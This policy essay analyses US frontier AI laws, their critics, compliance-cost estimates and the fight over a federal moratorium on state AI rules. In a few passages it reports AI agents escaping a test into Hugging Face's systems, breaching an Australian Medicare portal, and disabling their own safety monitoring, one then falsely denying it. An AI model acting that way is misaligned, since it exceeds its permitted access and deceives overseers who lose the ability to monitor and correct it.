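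SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. The law does not set a safety standard, so a company that writes a vague framework commits itself to little. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that legislators narrowed the bill in response to opposition. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

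New York's RAISE Act originally set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a softer final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It cut the maximum penalties by 90% and adopted California's revenue threshold, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

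Illinois then went further than either state. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with the law, including its own published framework, but does not have to decide whether the model is safe. The draft Great American AI Act in Congress also includes outside audits.

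Illinois partly addressed Stout's worry that auditors will go easy on the companies that pay them. It bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the findings, but the developer still chooses the auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also warns that few firms will be qualified at first, because financial auditors may know little about AI safety and safety researchers may never have done an audit.

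| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply above | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Bars release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
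| Maximum penalty | 10% of computation cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, most duties 2028 |

The lawmakers estimate that the three states together make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). Few large developers could afford to give up all three markets.

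### Uses or models

Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that states should police harmful uses of AI through their general laws, and that Congress should bar states from regulating models and the laboratories that build them. The argument is that the same model can write a contract, tutor a child or find a flaw in a bank's software, so only the harmful uses need policing.

But Thierer wanted CAISI and its parent agency to oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and said Congress could give them more authority and money to do it. He argued that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence the job requires. He was disputing which level of government should regulate models, while accepting that oversight should cover the models themselves and not only their uses.

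Supporters of SB 1047 replied that limits on use come too late. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that once somebody has built an unsafe system, nobody can enforce limits on what people do with it, "let alone on the systems themselves". This seems exaggerated for ordinary products, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a customer. The argument is strong for open-weight and stolen models. It also applies to models that cause trouble before they have any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, which rules on AI in lending or medicine would not have covered.

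All three states still regulate models rather than particular uses. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which a use-based law would probably miss. But the states addressed Newsom's complaint about basic functions. A developer publishes one framework and a report on each new model, and someone who uses the model to summarize email has no new duties.

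### Thresholds that go out of date

Chilson and the other signers had a good argument about the $100 million threshold. A company that trained a model above it would stay under the law indefinitely, while a competitor could train an equally good model for less six months later and have no obligations. If the price of computation halved every year, a training run that cost $120 million one year would cost $60 million the next, and the second developer would be exempt even though its model was just as dangerous. SB 1047 required a state agency to update the threshold for the number of operations every year from 2027, but it fixed the $100 million in the statute and adjusted it only for inflation, so the agency could not have solved this problem.

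Revenue is in some ways a better measure than the cost of a training run, because it is easier to check and does not fall when chips improve. The new laws also count the computation that developers use to refine a model after its first training. However, revenue reflects the size of a company, not the danger of its model. A well-funded start-up with few sales could build one of the world's most capable models and have to file only a basic report and notices of serious incidents.

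California's legislators admitted in SB 53 that smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risks. From 2027, a state department must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, but it cannot make those changes itself, so the law could easily lag behind the technology.

Some evidence supports the critics. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* (2026) cites a test by Aisle, a company that fixes software flaws. Aisle gave eight cheap open-weight models the code containing the best-known flaw found by Anthropic's Mythos. All eight detected the flaw, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters. The test was easier than what Mythos did because Aisle had already picked out the relevant code, and Aisle has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the test suggests that dangerous skills can appear in models far below any threshold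 in these laws.

The narrower laws have answered this objection less than the other four. But it is an argument for a better way to decide which models the law covers. A legislature could define covered models by what they can do, though a developer would then have to test a model before knowing whether the law applied.

### Liability and open-weight models

The letter's signers thought SB 1047 would lead to a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI" near the frontier. If a developer might be liable for what others do with copies it cannot withdraw, the safest choice is not to publish the weights.

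Wiener changed the bill to address this. The duty to be able to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million on substantial further training took on the developer's duties. Wiener cited this arrangement in defending the bill, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Brookings agrees that the problem had been real, because under the May draft a person could alter someone else's model indefinitely without becoming responsible for it. The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

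These changes helped, but someone who removed a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars would still not have counted as a developer, and the original developer's safety protocol would have had to account for such modifications. How much this would have discouraged open release would have depended on how courts interpreted "reasonable care". Ball called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models", which seems a fair description of the uncertainty.

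The critics won on this objection. None of the three state laws makes a developer liable for what its users do, although victims can still sue under ordinary negligence law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the New York law expressly gives private citizens no right to sue under it. Illinois made the same choice. The drawback is that these laws do little about the case that worried SB 1047's supporters, in which a developer releases a dangerous open-weight model, describes the risk honestly and breaks no rule.

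### Licensing and large companies

From the New World's *Block SB 1047* warned that the bill would "permanently entrench large AI companies over startups". Thierer made a similar point to the House about state AI rules in general, quoting a line from an interview with the writer Jennifer Pahlka, "paperwork favors the powerful". Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* replied that, apart from some protection for whistleblowers, the bill did not apply to anyone who trained a model for less than $100 million. Very few start-ups spend that much.

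The Assembly committee's June draft of SB 1047 came closer to a licensing regime than the committee admitted when it insisted that the bill was not one. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final bill in September dropped the certificate and kept the yearly audit, which weakened the objection that the bill amounted to licensing.

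New York's law somewhat resembles a licensing rule. Large developers may not operate a frontier model in the state until they have filed a statement of who owns them and where they do business, and paid their share of the program's costs. But no official judges the model, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees, which is trivial for a company with at least $500 million in revenue. Small developers do not have to file or pay the fees.

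The objection fits some federal proposals much better. Reason (2025) described a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment. A start-up waiting for that approval would use up its money while an established company kept selling its older models. The Trump administration has also restricted access to models without a new statute. Ed Tarnowski of R Street reported that Anthropic paused the rollout of two models in June 2026 after a federal decision barred foreign nationals from using them.

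### The bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Sanders and Casar, is far more drastic than anything the states have passed. It would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. It would also ban systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new cabinet-level agency would supervise the destruction of any banned system, and all advanced AI development would stop until the agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Common Dreams presents the bill as a response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

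In their September 28 article for the R Street Institute, Thierer and Thielman attack the prison terms, the open-ended pause and the new department, and warn of damage to free speech and the economy. They cite a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. Earlier in 2026, Sanders proposed that the public take half of the leading AI companies and that a national fund share out AI's profits. They argue that this contradicts his plan for a pause, because halting the industry would leave the government much less to share.

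The criticism of the pause is accurate, since the pause has no end date and depends on how quickly a new agency can write rules. The charge of contradiction is weaker, because a senator can consistently want to tax existing AI products and prohibit a kind that he thinks could kill everyone. Thierer and Thielman also suggest that the bill's real purpose may be government control instead of safety, but they offer little evidence about motives.

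The definition of superintelligence may be the biggest weakness in Bernie Sanders's bill to ban it. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If that is right, the bill would outlaw current products, although its sponsors describe it as a ban on future superintelligence.

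Opposition to the bill extends well beyond the deregulatory camp. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) rejects a permanent ban by one country, although he thinks a temporary pause may be necessary and told the Senate in 2023 that the United States needs an AI agency. As his view shows, the case against this bill doesn't apply to SB 53 or the Illinois audits, which don't stop anyone from building AI systems.

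### Are the risks still speculative?

On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Daniel Castro argued in ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026) that AI's benefits are already tangible, while "many of the most dire risks remain speculative", and that a ban would give China an advantage without removing the risks. His wording is measured, since nobody has yet used AI to kill thousands of people, and he wants Congress to strengthen safety research and testing.

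The risk of hacking is harder to call speculative. Anthropic first limited access to Mythos to about 50 organizations, and later to about 200. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents reproduce real software flaws, Mythos scored 83.1 percent and Anthropic's public model, Opus 4.6, scored 66.6 percent. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an outside review by the research group Epoch AI (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI was less sure how much Mythos helped in finding them. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable, but the review suggests that it did not invent the danger.

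OpenAI's disclosures concern a different risk, that an AI system will do things nobody asked for. The company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 16, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In June an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). In two later cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

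Such failures have now occurred, though critics in 2024 could still treat them as hypothetical. They do not prove that a catastrophe is coming, and how much worse they could get remains speculative.

The state laws might not have brought many of these cases to light. California requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", which usually involves a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A breach of a data portal that hurt nobody probably doesn't qualify. An agent that deceives its developer to get around monitoring might, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The public knows about OpenAI's cases mainly because OpenAI chose to publish them.

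R Street accepted Mythos's capabilities but disputed restrictions as the remedy. Tarnowski argues that the software flaws were there all along, and that AI only speeds up the old race between attackers and defenders to find them. Like Stout, he worries that restrictions will leave defenders, such as banks, hospitals and utilities, without the best tools. He concedes that powerful models in attackers' hands "could pose profound risks", so he no longer objects that the risks are speculative.

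Federal policy has moved partly in his direction. In July the Trump administration launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that uses frontier models to find software flaws and sends warnings and fixes to defenders, according to *AI* (2026), a monthly report by the law firm Mintz.

Tarnowski's argument depends on defenders being able to act as fast as attackers, and many can't. A hospital may need months to update old equipment, even if a model finds the flaw and writes the repair in an afternoon. If attackers speed up more than hospitals do, the danger grows, and a few months of restricted access could help a great deal. If small open-weight models can already find the same flaws, as the Aisle test suggests, restricting Mythos protects less than Anthropic hoped, but the danger is also more widespread than the word "speculative" implies.

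His argument also assumes a human attacker. Giving hospitals better tools would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from weakening their own monitoring.

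## Estimates of what AI laws cost

Opponents also object to the cost of AI laws, and some of the figures they use come from Will Rinehart of AEI. In his September 2025 testimony to the House, Thierer cited two of Rinehart's posts to support a warning that state rules could prove "even more costly and confusing" than Europe's. Both posts estimate the cost of particular American rules, not Europe's, using a method simple enough to check.

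### The formula

An estimate of compliance costs usually needs four inputs:

total cost = firms covered × (hours per firm × hourly wage + audit fees)

Suppose complying with a law takes each firm 2,000 staff hours a year at $100 an hour, which costs $200,000. The yearly total is $2 million if the law covers 10 firms and $2 billion if it covers 10,000. A yearly audit at $300,000 per firm would raise those totals to $5 million and $5 billion.

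The cost of an AI law depends far more on how many companies it covers than on hours and wages, which analysts argue about a good deal. Doubling the hours doubles the labor cost, but extending a law from frontier developers to every company that screens job applicants with software could multiply the total by a thousand or more.

In 2025, California's privacy agency narrowed rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity. The official ten-year cost estimate fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025).

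Lobbyists sometimes overlook which businesses a rule covers. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that these and other California rules will cost small businesses nearly $16,000 a year, and imagines the owner of a local coffee shop thinking twice about AI. But the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* counts 52,326 businesses affected by the agency's rules, at most 27,659 of them small. The rules generally cover a company only if it takes in more than about $28 million a year or trades in many people's personal data, and few coffee shops do either.

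### Asking language models for the hours

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examined two parts of the California package before the agency narrowed it. One required businesses to write risk assessments for certain uses of personal data. The other let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Rinehart chose them because AI bills in Colorado and Connecticut had similar provisions. He also examined a federal reporting rule for frontier developers, proposed under President Biden's executive order.

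Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) produced the official California figures in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*. They estimated that a risk assessment would take 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per firm. They did not know how many firms would have to write one, so they calculated the first-year cost for 25, 50 and 100 percent of the businesses covered by the state's privacy law. The results ranged from $89 million to $354 million, and they used the average, $207 million. The same approach gave $835 million for the rules on automated decisions.

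Rinehart dislikes that averaging. His preferred estimate keeps the official wages but assumes that all 52,326 businesses must comply. His estimate seems better as an upper limit than as a best guess, because a business that makes no automated decisions of this kind has no opt-out to offer.

He then told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours.

| Hours per firm | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
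|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting rule, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concluded that officials may be systematically underestimating the burden. Some of the gap probably exists because Behnke and colleagues counted only the work that the new rules would add. They acknowledged that a complete risk assessment typically takes months and several employees, but argued that existing law already requires most of it. A language model asked how long compliance takes may well count that work too.

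The official estimate of hours is also uncertain. Behnke and colleagues based the 120 hours on conversations with industry and in effect costed one assessment per firm, though some firms will need several. Rinehart cites a federal review of such paperwork estimates that found large errors in both directions. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

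Nobody has a record of the hours that real companies spent on compliance. Rinehart took his idea from a study that used language models to simulate 1,052 real people, based on interviews, and compared the simulations with those people's own answers. His compliance officers are invented, so there are no real answers to check the simulations against. Agreement among the models is only weak evidence for the estimates, since the models learned from much of the same text.

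### The ten-year totals

Using the official inputs, Rinehart calculates a ten-year cost of $4 billion to $7 billion for risk assessments and $18 billion to $28 billion for automated decisions, after discounting future costs at 2 percent a year. Both ranges appear to be about ten times too high.

The official cost estimates for risk assessments are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. That adds up to between $486 million and $765 million over ten years, before discounting, which lowers the total. The same calculation for automated decisions gives about $2 billion to $3.1 billion. Behnke and colleagues expected the whole package, including expensive cybersecurity audits, to average $1 billion a year over ten years. That total of about $10 billion is well below Rinehart's lowest figure for automated decisions alone.

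His other totals seem to be too high by the same factor. His preferred estimate for the two rules together, $39 billion to $61 billion, should be roughly $4 billion to $6 billion. His general claim that compliance could cost billions still holds, but a legislator would probably react differently to $5 billion over a decade than to $50 billion.

The second post that Thierer cited, Rinehart's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025), concerns AB 1018, a California bill on automated systems that make or assist important decisions about people, in areas from employment and health care to insurance and utilities. Rinehart had four models read the bill, estimate hours and choose wages, which ranged from about $65 to $250 an hour. The models also predicted which industries the bill would cover, and their lists ranged from 19 to 92 entries. Rinehart matched these industries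 with state business counts, then multiplied the hours, wages and number of businesses.

Most of his results fell between $2 million and $6 million per firm over ten years, with a maximum of $8.3 million. These totals are hard to reconcile with his yearly figures, in which the highest first-year cost for any firm is $132,000. A firm that paid twice that amount every year for a decade would spend $2.6 million.

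Rinehart suggests that the cost to the whole economy could reach the low trillions of dollars even if only 5 percent of companies had to comply. At $4 million per firm, a total of $1 trillion would require 250,000 firms, nearly five times as many as the state's privacy rules cover. He calls these numbers rough and says they are sure to be higher than the real impact. That warning is fair, but it leaves little reason to use the trillion-dollar estimate.

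His evidence from California's agencies is better. The University of California's health system expected to spend $42 million at first and about $24 million a year afterwards. The State Water Board warned that the bill's definition might cover Excel workbooks. Agencies have some reason to overestimate costs when they want a bill changed, but they know their own operations. If officials can't tell whether the bill covers a spreadsheet, nobody can estimate its coverage well, which is a good argument against the bill's wording.

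The wording of AB 1018 has also changed since then. In August 2026 the California Chamber of Commerce still called the bill's costs significant but acknowledged that amendments had reduced some of them (CalChamber 2026). Cost estimates tend to appear when a bill is at its broadest, and advocates can keep quoting them after legislators have narrowed it.

### What the same method gives for a frontier law

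Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, also used language models to estimate how long compliance with the RAISE Act would take. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours per developer in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $100 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $281,000 in staff costs. That is less than 0.06 percent of $500 million, the law's eventual revenue threshold.

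These hour estimates are for the June 2025 bill, which required outside audits that the final law dropped. Even if the models' estimates were ten times too low, the paperwork would be a minor expense for companies of this size. Opponents of frontier laws have better arguments about delay, liability and badly chosen thresholds. Compliance cost is a serious objection mainly to laws like AB 1018, which apply to ordinary businesses.

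### The count of "more than 1,000" bills

Supporters of a federal moratorium combine these costs with a count of state bills. In *1,000 AI Bills*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) reported that legislators had introduced 1,000 AI bills in a little over four months, almost eight a day. But they praise some of these bills, including ones to study AI or promote its use in government, and "right to compute" bills, which protect access to computing.

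Counts of AI bills and laws depend on what is included. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, found 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025, of which 144 became law. Its definition, explained in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), includes bills on study committees, regulatory sandboxes, driverless cars and facial recognition. It also counts New York's paired bills, one in each chamber, as two. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI, and found 210, of which 20 had passed.

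According to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, 67 of the 144 new laws concern deepfakes, 22 bind only public bodies, and 27 impose no requirements. The other 28 place specific duties on private developers or users of AI, and most of these are narrow, such as a rule on chatbots that pose as nurses. About one bill in 43 therefore became a law that regulates AI companies or their business customers.

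Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*. He judged that about 40 percent of the bills were not really about AI and about 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirements on developers. He would be surprised if more than 40 or so a year mattered for frontier development. Some people on the other side agree, including Dean Ball, who thought only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation when he was in the Trump White House, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). *More than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, an AEI article by Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), also describes most of the states' efforts as concrete problem-solving.

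The number of state AI bills is still growing. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, counts more than 1,500 in the 2026 sessions, although legislators turned toward narrower rules. Engine objects that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. This is a better argument than the number of bills, since even a few laws can be expensive if they conflict.

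But different laws can overlap without conflicting, so their costs do not simply add up. A frontier developer that reports incidents within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadlines in California, New York and Illinois, though California allows only 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Behnke and colleagues noted that companies following European or Colorado privacy law would already have done much of the work California requires. Adler's request that critics point to actual contradictions seems reasonable.

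### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

Counting compliance hours leaves out products that companies never launch, which Thierer's doctrine treats as the larger loss. *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine, 2025), a Cato paper by an FAI researcher, draws on existing research about regulation to apply this concern to state AI laws. Those laws are too new to have produced much direct evidence, so the closest evidence comes from Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

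Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), they estimated that GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, drove out about a third of available apps, and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They also modeled the app market with and without the law, and found that it reduced the long-run benefit to consumers by about a third. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the European Union and the United States before and after GDPR, and found that investment in European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones.

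These effects are large, and the evidence for them is far better than estimates of hours made with a language model, but the studies have weaknesses. The app study relies heavily on timing, so other changes to the store in 2018 could explain some of the exits. The investment study assumes that European and American funding would otherwise have risen and fallen together.

GDPR also applies to almost any organization that handles Europeans' personal data, from airlines to one-person app developers. Its record is therefore a fair warning about broad laws such as AB 1018, but it is much less relevant to SB 53, whose main duties fall on a handful of very large companies.

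### Benefits and avoided harms

Neither GDPR study puts a value on privacy, and Rinehart's totals include no benefits. He writes that the costs might be justified, but his main reply is that his figures leave out costs too. He argues that a community bank might drop automated credit scoring rather than pay $3 million to comply, and then lend to fewer people. That could happen, but the $3 million comes from his doubtful ten-year totals, and the bank would be less likely to give up a useful system to save a few hundred thousand dollars.

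Official estimates of benefits can be just as shaky. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) expected the costs of its original package to exceed the measured benefits only in the first year. In its final statement, it estimated $4.8 billion in costs and $282 billion in benefits over ten years. The measured benefit is a reduction in cybercrime, which has little to do with automated decisions. The same statement lists an alternative that costs four times as much and brings only two-thirds of the benefit, which suggests that the numbers do not all rest on the same assumptions. The agency puts no dollar value on fairer decisions about jobs and loans, the main purpose of laws like AB 1018.

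The break-even formula avoids having to guess the benefit of frontier laws. Under Rinehart's highest estimate for the RAISE Act, ten developers would together spend $2.8 million. If the law removed 1 percent of the risk of a $100 billion disaster, it would pay for itself when the yearly chance of that disaster was at least 0.28 percent, or about one in 360. Delays to useful models would raise that threshold, perhaps by a lot, but no one has measured them.

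## The campaign to block state AI laws

The usual remedy for a patchwork of state laws is for Congress to override them. On May 29, 2024, Adam Thierer of R Street published a short post proposing a learning-period moratorium on new AI rules. Within a year the House had passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. President Trump then tried to achieve part of the same goal by executive order.

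### From a think-tank post to the House

*Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (Thierer, 2024) reprinted the post for Congress's Joint Economic Committee six days after it appeared. Thierer's proposed moratorium would have stopped government from creating a general AI regulator, a licensing regime or open-ended liability for algorithms. It would also have preempted state and local laws that interfered with a national market. He didn't specify how long it would last. He conceded that education, insurance and law enforcement would need exemptions because states traditionally control them, and he wanted federal agencies to use the moratorium to review how existing rules already applied to AI.

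In April 2025 Thierer sent the idea of a moratorium on state AI laws to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) wrote that he would have preferred comprehensive preemption. He doubted that Congress could agree on the contents of a federal framework, and a pause would postpone that argument. At a minimum, he wanted to stop states from regulating the capabilities of frontier models, as SB 1047 would have done. He also wanted to block laws like Colorado's, which tries to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters.

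Besides the 1998 ban on internet access taxes, he cited as precedent a 2004 law that limits regulation of commercial human spaceflight. Those limits do not expire until 2028, which shows how long a temporary pause can last. But they apply to federal regulators, so they are a weak precedent for overriding the states.

The committee approved a ten-year moratorium on May 14, less than six weeks after Thierer's comments. Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, credits Thierer with suggesting the idea first. But Alvarez points out that large AI companies and their trade associations had also asked the White House for preemption that spring. The timing alone therefore doesn't show whose request the committee was answering.

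Thierer endorsed the committee's clause at a hearing later in May (*Adam Thierer Testimony*). He warned that developers faced both European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state mandates. His most useful example was Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, who had signed his state's AI law with misgivings and now supported a federal moratorium.

### What the ten-year clause covered

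The clause was part of HR 1, the House budget bill that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Because the ban applied to enforcement, it would have suspended existing laws and blocked new ones. The definitions were very broad. An automated decision system included any process based on data analytics that produces a score to influence a human decision, which would probably cover the tenant-screening scores landlords use.

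States could still enforce laws that carried criminal penalties or mainly helped companies deploy AI. Supporters said states could also keep general laws that treat AI like any other system doing the same job. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Lichfield, admitted that the clause might block some laws requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is AI. He thought a state could easily fix this by requiring all similar systems to disclose their key characteristics.

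The text protected fewer state laws than its supporters suggested. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer 2025) presented these protections as separate exceptions. But the bill joined them with "and", so read literally, it exempted a law only if the law both helped companies deploy AI and imposed no special requirements on it. An ordinary consumer-protection law would fail that test because its main purpose isn't to help companies deploy AI. Supporters could reply that such a law doesn't regulate AI, and that courts often presume against preemption when a statute is unclear. They may well be right, but courts would have had to settle the question.

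Frazier and Thierer also advised states worried about AI discrimination in lending to write rules for "all automated decision-making systems" instead. The clause also named automated decision systems, so it might have blocked those rules too.

Lichfield thought the House had gone much further than Thierer's original proposal, which he read as covering only rules on AI developers. This is only partly true, since Thierer had also singled out Colorado's law, which covers companies that use AI. But the House did drop Thierer's exemptions for education and insurance, and it left federal regulators free to write new rules. It also left out the learning Thierer had proposed, since the section required no study of existing law and its $500 million was for the Commerce Department's own computer systems.

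### Broadband money and the Senate vote

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions from these bills if they don't affect the budget or affect it only incidentally. A ban on enforcing state laws looked likely to violate that rule.

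Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays states to extend internet service. His version added $500 million to the $42.45 billion program and made a pause on AI regulation a condition of funding. Inside Global Tech explains that the link to federal spending made the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, more likely to rule favorably.

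Senators then argued over how much money a state could lose. If Congress split the new $500 million evenly among the fifty states, each would get $10 million, which California could easily give up to keep its AI laws. An even share of the whole program would be about $850 million. The parliamentarian decided that the condition could apply only to the new money, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). But Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at LawAI, concluded that courts would most likely read the text as applying the condition to the whole program. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* describes how a state that accepted any new money and then broke the moratorium could lose its earlier award too, which Cruz's office denied.

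| | Thierer's 2024 proposal | House bill | First Senate version | Cruz-Blackburn deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Not stated | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Who must hold back | Federal and state governments | States and localities | States taking broadband money, though critics read it more widely | Same dispute |
| Main exemptions | Education, insurance, law enforcement | Criminal laws, laws that help deployment, some general laws | Similar, but without criminal laws | Adds some laws protecting children and performers |

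R Street and Chilson supported the moratorium mainly because they thought differing state laws would burden small companies most. A post from AEI called it a "pragmatic compromise" and argued that Congress, not the states, should deal with conflicts in interstate commerce. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* argued that AI is a collection of different methods, so any law aimed at "AI" will be too broad or too narrow. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also backed it.

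Opposition to the moratorium was broader. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) cites a letter against the proposal from 260 Republican state legislators, 259 Democrats and one independent. Forty state attorneys general also opposed it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025), a statement from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat.

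Republican senators also had doubts. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) reported that Josh Hawley's office objected as soon as the Senate text came out. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against AI copies of artists' voices. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed during the final night of voting. Blackburn joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the provision, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

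The 99 to 1 result exaggerates how much the Senate opposed preemption. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, presumably because it was already lost. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, thinks it failed because of flawed drafting and the awkward changes needed to fit the budget rules, not because nearly every senator wanted to protect state AI laws. Still, its supporters could not secure even the 50 Republican votes they needed with the vice president breaking a tie.

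### The defense bill

Within five months of the vote, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt, although the Carnegie Endowment had thought the collapse of Republican support might deter Congress from trying again soon. By then, Cruz had released an AI framework and a bill to let companies seek relief from federal rules, and Thierer had returned to the House to argue for preemption at a hearing subtitled "A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?"

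On November 17, Punchbowl News reported that the leaders might put preemption in the annual defense bill, and Trump publicly backed the push the next day. The defense bill is attractive because Congress passes one every year and the Byrd rule does not apply to it. But it needs 60 votes in the Senate, so some Democrats would have had to agree to override state laws, and they had little reason to do so without federal protections in return. Congress passed the defense bill in December without the provision.

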